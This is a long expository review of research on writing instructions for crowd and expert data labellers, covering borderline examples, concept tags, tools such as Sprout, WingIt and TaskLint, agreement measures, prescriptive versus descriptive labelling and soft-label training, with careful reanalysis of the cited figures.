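Tags raised accuracy by 31.2 percentage points on Task 2a, where workers had started below 50%, but by only 4.0 points on Task 3b, where they had started at 92.9%. Most people would guess that a "toy dog" is a toy, so they gain little from being told. They are much less likely to guess that a "fake dog" is a wolf. (Pradhan and colleagues list this intent as the more intuitive of the two when they describe the tasks, but call it less intuitive when they discuss the results. The workers' accuracy supports the second description.)

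Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because workers who are already right 92.9% of the time have little room to improve. But tags also removed a larger share of the errors on the harder intent for each question: 70% on Task 1b versus 63% on Task 1a, 60% on Task 2a versus 39% on Task 2b, and 71% on Task 3a versus 56% on Task 3b.

The "fake dog" results are good evidence that workers learned what the requester wanted from the examples, and were not just more careful after seeing them. The two intents require opposite answers on 18 of the 36 images. Any one set of labels is wrong for one of the requesters on each of those 18, so its average accuracy across the two intents cannot exceed 75%, but workers who saw tags averaged 83%.

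### Whether random examples can hurt

Random examples raised accuracy on five of the six tasks. The average across all six rose from 72.4% to 78.1%, about a third of the improvement from tags. On Task 1b, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 66.4%.

Random examples could plausibly lower accuracy if they are mostly ordinary dogs and aeroplanes, because workers may conclude that the requester means "dog" in the ordinary sense and become surer that wolves don't count. For wolves and foxes, workers who saw random examples gave the answer the requester wanted 4 times out of 27, compared with 10 out of 27 for workers who saw no examples. This difference accounts for half of the overall drop.

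But the drop is 12 answers out of 324, and two groups of nine workers could easily differ by that much. In the versions of Tasks 1a and 1b without examples, workers saw the same question and images, and only the gold labels differed. The Task 1a group scored 75.6%, and the Task 1b group scores 72.2% when its answers are compared with the Task 1a gold labels. Two groups doing the same job therefore differed by 3.4 points, almost as much as the 3.7-point drop that random examples appeared to cause.

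Better evidence that irrelevant examples can do harm comes from language models. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models label political texts and scored them with F1, which falls when a labeller misses members of a category or includes items that don't belong. Random examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons, while examples similar to the text being labelled generally raised it. People may react differently, and an example can be similar to a text without being a borderline case.

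### Tags compared with pictures

Tags beat borderline pictures on all six tasks, by 1.2 to 10.5 points. If the two were equally good, tags would win all six by chance only 1 time in 64. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single difference in the table.

A likely explanation is that a picture leaves workers to infer why the requester accepted or rejected it. Someone who sees a robot dog marked "no" might conclude that the requester excludes robots, toys, or everything that isn't alive. The tag "robot dog" narrows down the possible reasons. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that a single picture may represent its concept badly, and that better or additional pictures might help.

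They also report that tags alone worked better than tags with pictures, which surprised them. Tags alone did better on only four of the six tasks, and the average across all six was 89.3% with tags alone and 88.6% with pictures added, so the experiment gives little reason to leave pictures out.

Pictures may matter more when workers cannot imagine the item from its name, as may happen with a rare feature in a medical image but rarely with a robot dog. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) found that adding pictures to detailed written instructions reduced severe errors at all five of the annotation providers it tested.

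### Kinds of image the workers had not been shown

A requester can't put every borderline case into the instructions, so it matters whether workers can extend a few examples to other cases. Pradhan and colleagues break down the results for Task 1b by kind of image. The number of images of each kind is not in their table, but one can work it out from the percentages:

| Kind of image (number) | Correct label | No examples | Random examples | Borderline pictures | Tags | Pictures and tags |
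|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and foxes (3) | yes | 37.0% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 74.1% | 48.1% |
| Robots (3) | no | 33.3% | 25.9% | 100% | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Statues (3) | no | 18.5% | 29.6% | 92.6% | 88.9% | 77.8% |
| Cartoons (5) | no | 62.2% | 57.8% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Stuffed toy (1), not in the instructions | no | 22.2% | 22.2% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Dog-related objects (3), not in the instructions | no | 74.1% | 59.3% | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |
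| Miscellaneous (5), not in the instructions | no | 88.9% | 82.2% | 75.6% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary dogs (5) | yes | 100% | 100% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 95.6% |

The borderline examples included robot dogs marked "no" but no stuffed toys, yet accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22.2% to 100%. Workers seem to have inferred from the robot dogs that other toys don't count either. Accuracy also reached 100% on dog-related objects, such as the dog-shaped cloud.

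The increase from 22.2% to 100% appears to come from a single image, on which correct answers rose from two out of nine to nine out of nine. Accuracy fell on the miscellaneous images, such as a hot dog or the written word "dog", which the instructions didn't mention either. Workers without examples labelled 40 of 45 correctly, while those who saw borderline cases labelled between 34 and 36 correctly. The examples seem to have helped with items that resembled them, but they may not settle every other borderline case.

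Labels for wolves and foxes improved much less than those for robots or cartoons. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that workers need some knowledge of animals to tell these species from dogs. That could explain errors on Task 2a, where a wolf is a "yes" and a husky is a "no". It doesn't explain errors on Task 1b, where both are a "yes" and a worker who mistakes a wolf for a husky still gives the right answer. Workers more likely recognised the wolves but were reluctant to call them dogs even after seeing an example. They may also have accepted that wolves counted without extending this to foxes.

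Tags and pictures differ most for these animals, with accuracy above 50% for tags (74.1%) and below it for pictures (44.4%). If each image had the average accuracy for its kind, a majority of three workers would be right about 83% of the time with tags but only 42% with pictures. Pictures improved individual answers about wolves, but not enough for voting to help.

### Majorities that stayed wrong

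Pradhan and colleagues also compared accuracy on ambiguous and clear kinds of image among workers who had seen random examples, which they describe as perhaps typical of what requesters provide. Accuracy was 98.6% on the clear kinds and 41.7% on the ambiguous ones in Task 1b, and 86.8% and 42.2% in Task 2a. In the other four tasks, accuracy on the ambiguous kinds ranged from 72.2% to 93.8%.

The paper concludes that the majority of nine workers was wrong on ambiguous images in Tasks 1b and 2a. However, the table describes the figures as worker accuracy, while the text describes them as majority-vote accuracy, and these can be very different. If only four of the nine workers label each image correctly, worker accuracy is 44% but majority-vote accuracy is zero.

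For Task 1b, at least, the figure is worker accuracy. It equals the unweighted average of the accuracies for the seven kinds of ambiguous image in the breakdown above, so the single stuffed toy counts as much as all five cartoons combined. If every answer counts equally, accuracy on ambiguous images is 48.3% (100 of 207 answers).

The majority can be right on some images even when average accuracy is below 50%, because the correct answers may be concentrated on those images. With nine workers per image, the majority is right when at least five answer correctly. The three wolf and fox images received only four correct answers in total, so the majority was wrong on all three. The five miscellaneous images received 37 correct answers out of 45, so the majority was right on at least four of them.

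Applying the same reasoning to each kind of image gives between 8 and 16 wrong majorities among the 23 ambiguous images. Pradhan and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad as stated, but majorities of nine workers still mislabelled at least a third of the ambiguous images. The paper includes no breakdown by kind of image for Task 2a, so the same check isn't possible there.

Pradhan and colleagues link these failures to unintuitive intents. On Task 1b, that explains the errors on wolves and foxes, but those were only 23 of the 107 wrong answers on ambiguous images. Most of the others came from workers who counted robots, statues, cartoons and other representations as dogs, and these answers would also be wrong under the more intuitive intent. The question did not specify whether the dog had to be real, and the random examples evidently did not make this clear.

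### How far the results can be trusted

The best-supported finding is that borderline examples improve accuracy when workers misunderstand the intent. All three versions with borderline examples gave higher accuracy than the version without examples on all six tasks, by at least 17 points on Tasks 1b, 2a and 3a. Those gaps are much larger than the 3.4-point difference between the two groups that did the same job.

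Smaller differences are much weaker evidence. If the same nine people labelled all the images, one person who misunderstood the 23 ambiguous ones could lower a group's accuracy by 7 points. The 14.8% accuracy for wolves and foxes is also less precise than it looks, since it is based on only 27 answers, four of them correct.

The design also favoured the procedure. The researchers acted as the requester, writing the questions, setting the intents and choosing the borderline examples. They knew exactly what they wanted, unlike the requesters in the second section, who were still making up their minds. Some of the test images came from the same kind of worker search as the examples, so the instructions covered the kinds of borderline case that workers would later see. A real requester's data might contain few of the cases that workers find on the web, and many that they miss. Pradhan and colleagues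 acknowledge this last risk, and note that some data has no public equivalent to search.

Borderline images were also unusually common, at 23 of the 36. On Task 1b, tags raised accuracy on these images from 55% to 89%. In a collection where only 5% of the images were borderline, the same improvement would raise overall accuracy by 1.7 points. That could still be worthwhile if the borderline cases matter to the requester, but it would be easy to miss in an overall score. Tags may also slightly reduce accuracy on clear images. Workers who saw tags labelled 41 of 45 ordinary dogs correctly and those without examples labelled all 45 correctly, though a difference of four answers is too small to be sure.

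The experiment covered one type of task and one subject, dogs. It did not compare costs, so it doesn't show whether paying people to search is better value than having the requester spend an hour thinking of borderline cases. The requester also can't easily reuse the labels for a different purpose. Under Revolt, a requester who changes their mind about robot dogs can relabel the category, but with this method workers would have to label the images again with new examples.

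The journal version of the study, published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in May 2022, has the same accuracy figures as Pradhan and colleagues' December 2021 version but makes more cautious claims. The earlier version says "We show that the crowd can find and provide useful ambiguous examples", while the later one offers "initial evidence". A new limitations section says the sample was too small for significance tests and calls the results indicative. The researchers have also permanently lost much of the data, so nobody can run more detailed tests on the original answers.

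### Later versions of the idea

Nobody appears to have repeated the dog experiment with more workers, but later studies have tested similar procedures in which language models find the borderline cases and label the data.

He and colleagues' study of tutoring sessions supports asking the requester to judge examples rather than edit rules. The two experts each spent just under three hours labelling and explaining 60 disputed remarks, and revising the guidelines from their answers raised accuracy from 53.4% with the early draft to 64.9%. When the experts instead edited revisions proposed by a model, accuracy was between 52.0% and 53.7%, but the editing took each of them less than an hour.

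As in the dog experiment, the gains were greatest where labellers had done worst. F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.568 for the ten categories on which the models had disagreed most, and from 0.660 to 0.727 for the ten on which they had disagreed least. But these experts had already spent six months discussing the categories, so they probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted than most requesters do at the start of a project.

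*Co-DETECT* (2025) describes a system that produces something close to concept tags. A language model labels a collection of texts, reports its confidence in each label and explains why the doubtful cases are difficult. The system groups similar explanations and proposes a rule for each group. An expert accepts, edits or ignores each rule, and the model labels the texts again. In tests with GPT-4.1, one round raised F1 from 0.214 to 0.252 for hate speech and from 0.282 to 0.305 for negative emotions.

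The score for positive emotions rose much further, from 0.030 to 0.330. The model had rarely recognised positive emotions that the original guidelines didn't name, so this was another case in which the labeller's interpretation was far from what the requester wanted.

All ten people who tried the system, five of them co-authors of the study, were satisfied with its help. Four worried that it might miss borderline cases. That concern seems justified, because the system selects texts that the model labels with low confidence, so the expert has no reason to look at a text that the model mislabels with high confidence. The workers who searched the web for unclear cases did not have this limitation, since they could suggest a case that everyone else would have labelled without hesitation.

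## Which changes to instructions improve labels, and which do not

Besides adding borderline examples, requesters can try out a draft of the instructions on a few workers, write longer explanations, add pictures, or train workers before the job starts. Researchers have tested all of these, but the sizes of the effects are hard to compare because some researchers measured accuracy, some measured agreement, and some only asked requesters which version they preferred.

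### Trying out a draft

The simplest approach is a small trial run, which Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues call a prototype task in *Prototype Tasks*. Three to seven workers attempt a few items and comment on the design, and the requester revises it before publishing the full job. To test this, the researchers asked seven experienced requesters to design three tasks each, and gave them the results workers were supposed to produce. In one task, workers classified ten websites as supporting marijuana legalisation, opposing it, or neither. A possible borderline case was an online newspaper that neutrally reported a court decision in favour of legalisation. The other tasks were copying answers from web pages and summarising a video.

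The researchers then ran the original and revised designs on Mechanical Turk, assigning workers to one or the other at random. The requesters compared pairs of results without knowing which design had produced them, and preferred the revised design's results 51 times and the original's 31 times. The chi-square statistic is (51 − 31)² / 82 = 4.88, above the 3.84 threshold for significance, but the test assumes the 82 judgements were independent, and only seven people made them.

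Even if the revised designs were better, clearer rules may not have been the reason. About half of the workers' comments (49%) concerned the user interface or accessibility, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing the forms. The study also had no comparison group of requesters who revised their designs without feedback, and second drafts are often better than first ones.

Comments like these take time to read and may not mention the borderline cases. Bragg, Mausam and Weld, in *Sprout*, describe a system that asks workers about those cases directly:

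1. Workers label a small sample using the requester's draft instructions.
2. The system selects items that may be confusing, such as those on which workers disagreed.
3. Other workers decide whether each selected item could have more than one correct answer under the instructions. If it could, they write a rule to settle it. If not, they write a test question and explain the answer.
4. The system groups the items by the rules that workers wrote, such as "is a toy bird".
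5. The requester looks through the groups, revises the instructions and chooses test questions, then repeats the process if necessary.

Workers who write a rule also propose whether such items should count, but Sprout discards the proposal because only the requester can decide. Sometimes several workers said that an item had only one correct answer but disagreed about what it was. Sprout treats these items as ambiguous too.

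Eleven students, most of whom had been requesters, used Sprout for one task and a version of Kulesza and colleagues' grouping tool for another. Most preferred Sprout. Two experts, who did not know which tool each student had used, then rated the instructions from 1 to 5 according to how many kinds of ambiguous item they covered. On a task about pictures of cars, the experts' average ratings were 4.0 and 3.2 for instructions written with Sprout and 2.8 and 2.0 for those written with the other tool, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.11). On a task about travel websites, the ratings did not differ.

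Bragg and colleagues did not measure label accuracy, because each requester had their own idea of the category and no gold labels matched it. Instructions that cover more kinds of ambiguous item should help workers, but only if workers read and understand them.

### Questions and edits during the job

A trial run can reveal only the problems that come up in the sample. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) therefore let workers raise problems during the main job. A worker who found the instructions unclear could ask a question or edit the text, and had to propose an answer either way. In two versions of the system, the requester confirmed or corrected the proposal within three minutes. In the other two, the worker carried on without waiting, and the proposal appeared in the instructions for later workers unless the requester rejected it.

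The researchers planted 65 ambiguities in 34 web-search tasks and assigned 304 workers at random to one of these versions or to ordinary instructions. In the system's main example, the task is to find the release date of "Harry Potter", without any indication of which film. The percentages of correct results were as follows:

| Method | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Worker edits, requester confirms | 63.7% |
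| Worker asks, requester confirms | 62.7% |
| Worker asks, own guess stands | 41.2% |
| Worker edits, own guess stands | 40.2% |
| No way to ask or edit | 39.2% |

Asking questions and editing the instructions worked equally well, but only when the requester replied. Without a reply, correct guesses helped later workers and wrong ones misled them. Manam and Quinn suggest that these effects cancelled out. Re-voting in the Revolt experiment also failed without the requester's input.

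These were search tasks rather than labelling tasks. More than a third of the results were wrong even though the researchers acted as the requester and replied promptly, possibly in part because workers don't ask about ambiguities they haven't noticed. When asked for the price of an iPhone, some workers in the United States answered in dollars and some in India answered in rupees.

### Automatic warnings about wording

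Software can check instructions before any worker sees them. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) describes a tool that warns requesters about missing units, imprecise words such as "a lot", and names with several meanings, such as "Columbus". The researchers told twenty novice requesters which answers workers should find, but not how to word the request. The requesters wrote instructions for 60 web-search tasks and then revised them in response to the warnings.

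When 439 workers did the tasks, the odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high with the revised instructions. Manam and colleagues describe this as 1.58 times more accurate results, but an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise accuracy from 50% to only 61%, for example, or from 80% to 86%. As with prototype tasks, nobody revised their instructions without the tool, so some of the improvement may have come simply from having a second try at writing them.

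The requesters found 154 of the 330 warnings useful. They accepted 12 of 15 warnings about missing units, but only 1 of 14 about contradictory steps. Such warnings are less suited to labelling tasks, where the wording may look clear. "Is there a dog in this image?", for example, has no missing units or imprecise quantities. TaskLint relied on the language tools of 2022. A current language model could probably suggest statues and wolves as borderline cases, but the requester would still have to decide whether they count.

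### Longer text, pictures and second checks

Longer instructions do not necessarily improve labels. In the experiment in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, 708 Mechanical Turk workers and 156 professional annotators outlined surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. Each used one of three sets of instructions: a minimal text of 168 words, an extended text of 446 words with counterexamples and uncommon cases, or an extended text of 961 words with pictures, including pictures of rare cases.

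The extended text made no significant difference. The number of severe errors, in which an outline did not overlap the correct one, rose by a median of 0.4% across the five annotation providers. When the researchers added pictures, severe errors fell by a median of 33.9%. The odds of a severe error were then 0.37 times the odds with the minimal text. If 20% of outlines had severe errors with the minimal text, that reduction in odds would lower the share to about 8.5%.

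The pictures may not account for all of the improvement, because the instructions with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text. Still, most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments, where pictures in the instructions can show things that are hard to describe.

The choice of workers had a larger effect than the choice of instructions. With the same instructions, a professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker. Part of this gap came from spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) classed about 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk as spam and found none from the annotation companies. The companies were also cheaper, at between 24.5% and 81.5% of the Mechanical Turk cost for the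 same images.

Rädsch and colleagues also tested whether having a second person check the work improves it. At each of the four companies, experienced reviewers checked every image and corrected the outlines where they thought it necessary. With the two longer sets of instructions, the median score for overlap with the correct outlines did not change at two of the companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Better instructions improved the outlines more. Review probably helped so little because the reviewers used the same instructions as the annotators, and a reviewer who misreads a rule the same way as the annotator will approve the mistake.

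### Training and testing workers

A good rule has no effect on workers who skip or misunderstand it. One remedy is gated instructions, in which workers must complete an interactive tutorial and pass a test before starting the job. Many requesters instead hide questions with known answers among the real items. Bragg and colleagues explain that hidden questions are meant to catch careless workers, while the gated test checks whether workers have understood the rules.

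Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, used gated instructions to collect crowd labels for training a model that finds facts in text, such as where a person has lived. Earlier researchers had found that crowd labels hardly improved such models, but the labels collected with gated instructions raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.60 in one comparison.

That increase was measured against methods that used no crowd labels, so it can't be attributed to gating alone. The case for gating depends on the contrast with the earlier attempts, which may have differed in other ways. The effects of training and screening are also hard to separate, because the tutorial teaches workers the rules and the test removes those who haven't learned them.

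The test, like a set of gold labels, has to include borderline items to reveal a misreading that workers share. If it includes toy dogs, the tutorial has to explain the rule about toys first. Otherwise the test would reject workers for failing to guess the rule.

### Revising rules in rounds

Teams of trained annotators often improve their guidelines over several rounds. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes this process for a project on enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. For example, in one tweet the writer argued that a woman had caught the disease she was vaccinated against, so the vaccine was "not a classic vaccine". The unstated premise is that someone who has had a classic vaccine doesn't get the disease.

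Three students independently labelled 156 tweets in four sets, and met after each set to discuss them. The project measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement one would expect by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

When the students had to decide only whether a tweet contained an enthymeme, alpha was 0.018 in the first set. It rose in the second set, for which they had to write out the premises and conclusion of each argument. It reached 0.454 in the third set, after the team defined more precisely which political content counted, but fell to 0.310 in the fourth.

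The timing suggests that the new rules helped, but practice and discussion could also explain the rise. Each set contained different tweets, and with only about 40 per set, alpha could change considerably by chance.

Pastor and Oostdijk link the fall in the fourth set to Annotator 1, whose work deteriorated in streaks, especially towards the end of sets. This does not fit the agreement figures very well. Annotators 1 and 3 agreed closely on the fourth set, with a kappa of 0.746, so most of the disagreement must have involved Annotator 2. Annotator 1 may still have done poor work, often choosing the same label as Annotator 3 but reconstructing the argument badly.

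Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. Suppose two workers label 100 images, 40 of real dogs, 20 of dog statues and 40 of other objects, for a requester who doesn't want statues labelled as dogs. One worker labels the statues as dogs and the other doesn't, so they disagree on 20 images. Alpha is about 0.60 and their average accuracy is 90%. A project manager then adds the rule "anything shaped like a dog counts" without asking the requester, and both workers follow it. Alpha rises to 1, but accuracy falls to 80%.

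To rule this out, the requester has to label some borderline items and compare the workers' answers with those labels. The risk is smaller when the researchers who want the labels also write the rules, as in the enthymeme project. But annotators can still apply a rule badly, and Pastor and Oostdijk acknowledge that a reconstructed argument can meet their logical test and still be a misreading of the tweet.

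### A definition that did not produce agreement

Workers may take a definition seriously and still disagree about how to apply it. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people whether each of 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. They randomly assigned 25 people to see Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

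Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and was not consistently higher in the group that saw the definition. But people in that group wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who didn't see it. The group that saw the definition also gave the same answer to the questions about hate speech and banning in all but 18 of 500 cases, which suggests that they had partly adopted Twitter's view of what to ban.

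The definition prohibited promoting violence against people, or attacking or threatening them, on grounds such as ethnicity or religion. It did not specify how harsh a generalisation must be to count as an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is clearly a generalisation but not clearly hate speech. They recommend more detailed instructions, though some of the disagreement may reflect differences in values that no definition would remove. With only 20 tweets and 56 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

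### Examples that workers copied

Examples can mislead workers if they have irrelevant features in common. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 data sets for which crowd workers had written test items, mostly questions, after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a data set's instructions followed the same pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the items workers wrote. For one data set, workers wrote questions about how long events last. All three examples began "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the test set, although there are other ways to ask, such as "what is the duration of".

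Some of these similarities would have occurred anyway. In one data set, about 40% of the workers' questions began with "what" and a verb such as "is" or "did", but only 14% of the examples had this form. Better evidence of the examples' influence comes from a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of their questions about duration when the instructions included examples, and in 38% when they didn't. On a second task, the share that followed the examples' pattern was 32% with examples and 8% without.

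Workers who label images could also rely too closely on examples, although their task differs from writing questions and their mistake would be misunderstanding a rule rather than copying wording. If every "no" example is a grey stone statue, they may conclude that painted statues are allowed. A requester can reduce this risk by varying the features that don't matter. Parmar and colleagues recommend diverse examples and suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a larger pool.

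### Length, cost and relabelling

The total time spent reading instructions depends on how many people have to read them. At 250 words a minute, an extra 500 words take each person two minutes. For 10,000 images, that adds 40 minutes in total if 20 people label 500 each, but over 33 hours if 1,000 people label ten each. Long instructions therefore suit a small, stable team better, though even a professional team may not absorb a 140-page manual.

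Longer instructions are also not reliably better. In the Sprout study, requesters who used Sprout wrote instructions for the travel task that were about 50% longer (1,672 characters compared with 1,110), but the experts did not rate them higher. On the car task, the experts rated instructions written with Sprout higher, although these were not longer.

Finding unclear rules early can be cheap. In the Sprout study, three workers commented on each of 300 items and were paid 5 cents per image in the car task and 7 cents per website in the travel task. The comments therefore cost $45 and $63, not counting the initial labels or platform fees. A sample of the same size would cost no more for a collection of a million images. The requester's time may cost more than the workers' pay, particularly in a system like WingIt, where someone has to be available to answer questions. Waiting for answers also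 raised the median time per task from 136 seconds to 173.

Changing a rule partway through a job may also make earlier labels wrong. When the requester in WingIt rejected a guess that workers had been following, the system discarded the results they had produced while following it.

A requester who changes the instructions may not have to relabel everything. Suppose workers have labelled 10,000 images, 4,000 of them "dog", and the requester then decides to exclude statues. If the labels are otherwise reliable, only the 4,000 "dog" images need checking, because excluding statues cannot turn a "no dog" into a "dog". With five workers per image, that takes 20,000 judgements, compared with 50,000 for relabelling every image. If the requester includes statues instead, only the 6,000 "no dog" images need checking.

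Categories like Revolt's would make the change even cheaper, but Bragg and colleagues point out that having workers explain and categorise every disputed item in a large data set is too expensive. It costs less to settle the rules before most of the labelling begins. In the enthymeme project, all five annotators on the final team labelled and discussed a shared set of tweets, and the team finalised the guidelines before labelling the rest.

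### Writing a clarification

Accuracy improved most clearly when the requester gave workers a decision they could not have worked out for themselves. The requester's replies in WingIt supplied such decisions, as did the borderline examples in the dog experiment and the comprehensive guidelines in the Revolt experiment. Twitter's definition of hateful conduct made the instructions longer but still left people to decide the hard cases.

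Workers' repeated mistakes can show the requester which decisions are missing from the instructions. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares labels from experts, students, crowd workers and a language model. It treats systematic misinterpretations as a sign that parts of its guidelines were still ambiguous.

Consider the project on automated driving that asked annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians, which left it unclear whether someone on a scooter was relevant. The original rule amounted to this:

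> Mark all relevant pedestrians.

Suppose the company uses a separate model to predict the movements of cyclists and motorcyclists. (This detail and the new rule are invented.) The requester could write:

> Mark every person who is not inside a vehicle, except people riding bicycles, motorcycles or motor scooters. We label those riders in a separate task because they move differently.
>
> **Mark:** a person standing on an electric kick scooter at a crossing.
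>
> **Do not mark:** a person riding a motor scooter at the same crossing.

The first sentence replaces "relevant" with a boundary that annotators can apply to what they see. The second gives a reason, which can help with cases the rule doesn't mention. None of the experiments above tested adding a reason, but the reason supplies some of the context that annotators on driving projects often lack.

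The two cases answer the original question about scooters and show that it depends on the type of scooter. Both take place at a crossing, so annotators are less likely to think that the location matters. But one person is standing and the other is probably sitting, a difference the requester may not have intended. An annotator who skims the rule and relies on the examples might conclude that seated people don't count, and leave out someone in a wheelchair.

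The requester could find this out by giving a few annotators the draft and a picture of a wheelchair user, who should be marked under the rule. If several don't mark the person, the requester should add the wheelchair user as a third case. The trial might also reveal cases that the rule doesn't settle, such as a life-size photograph of a person on a bus shelter.

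## When one clear rule is the wrong remedy

The company labelling pedestrians can settle the scooter question with a rule because it knows what its model has to predict. A rule would be less suitable for a survey of what people find offensive, because the labels would reflect the rule rather than people's own views.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of labelling project in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labelling, workers apply the requester's rule even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, workers report their own views, and their disagreements are part of the result.

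The case for descriptive labelling is strongest when the people who would be outvoted have something in common. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. A group that makes up a tenth of the workers will hold a majority on fewer than 1% of randomly chosen five-person panels, so its views would rarely decide a label under majority voting. A written rule can also exclude the group's views if none of its members help to write it.

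The case for prescriptive labelling is that somebody often has to act on the label. A social media company must either remove a comment or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect the same treatment regardless of who labelled the training data. A written rule also lets people see which view the company has adopted and argue against it, which they cannot do if the labels rest on the unrecorded opinions of a few labellers.

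### What happens between the two

Röttger and colleagues tested the distinction on 200 Twitter posts about which earlier annotators had split two to one. They randomly divided 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, and every group labelled all 200 posts as hateful or not:

| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
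| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same question about criteria (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement was 73.9%, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The detailed guidelines made a large difference to agreement, but the experiment did not measure accuracy.

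Workers in the control group had to apply criteria, but their definition of hate speech required only that a post be abusive and target a protected group or its members. They agreed with each other no more than the workers who gave personal opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their workers. Workers in the control group probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. A requester who received their labels would think the labels were based on a policy when they were mostly based on opinions.

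In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that a worker has made a mistake or the guidelines need work, while in a descriptive project it may be a finding. If the instructions mix the two, the requester cannot tell whether to correct a disagreement or keep it, so the labels are hard to use for either purpose. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 data sets of abusive language and judged that two did not clearly fit either approach. One gave workers 11 criteria for hate speech, but one was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which is a matter of opinion.

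### Asking about features or about violations

A requester who has settled on a rule must still decide what to ask workers. One option is to break the rule into simple factual questions and infer violations from the answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared this with asking about violations directly.

The researchers wrote four short codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of Mechanical Turk workers, who didn't see the code, said whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker ticked any of the three. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then chose the features that justified their answer. Each code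 had 2,000 items, with 20 workers per item in each group.

Workers asked about features produced more violations under all four codes than workers asked to judge violations directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 37.8% of meals, the two groups' answers differed significantly. The two methods should have given the same labels if judging a violation were only a matter of spotting the features.

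Some of the gap could come from combining three answers. A worker who wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time, independently, will flag 14% of harmless items. But workers judging violations were less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. In a smaller test, asking about the features before the violation made no significant difference. Telling the feature group what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office, did not eliminate the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

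The difference carried over to trained models. When the researchers tested models against people's direct judgements, those trained on labels derived from features flagged too many violations. They lost about as much accuracy as they would have if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted. This comparison treats the direct judgements as correct. A school that wants strict enforcement of its meal policy might prefer the labels derived from features, but it should make that choice knowingly.

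(Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature questions "descriptive", but they do not mean what Röttger and colleagues mean by the word. They count both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive, because neither asks workers to judge a violation.)

### Training on the whole vote

A requester who wants to preserve disagreement can train a model on the distribution of answers, often called a soft label. Suppose six of nine workers call a comment offensive. A majority vote would give the comment a training target of 1, while the soft label would be 6/9, or about 0.67.

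Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the target. With target y and the model's probability q that the comment is offensive, a standard choice is

loss = −[y × ln q + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

| Model's probability of "offensive" | Loss with the 6-to-3 target | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 67% | 0.637 | 0.405 |
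| 95% | 1.033 | 0.051 |

The loss on the majority label keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label. The loss on the soft label is lowest when the model gives the majority label a probability of 67%, the share of workers who chose it, and rises if the model becomes more certain than that.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the strongest claim for this method, arguing that when the uncertainty is genuine, "the annotation distribution is the ground truth" and a single label is only a crude approximation of it. This is persuasive if the aim is to predict how a population would answer, but nine workers are a small sample. With a 6-to-3 vote, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would find the comment offensive runs from about 35% to 88%. Röttger and colleagues say representing the range of views on each item takes dozens or even hundreds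 of workers.

The results so far are mixed. In the enthymeme project, Pastor and Oostdijk found that soft labels raised a model's recall on implicit enthymemes (the share it found) from 0.608 to 0.706. Annotators disagreed most about these cases, and majority voting had labelled many of them "none". But recall can also rise because a model applies a label more readily, and the training method differed in other ways, so they do not attribute the gain to the disagreement alone.

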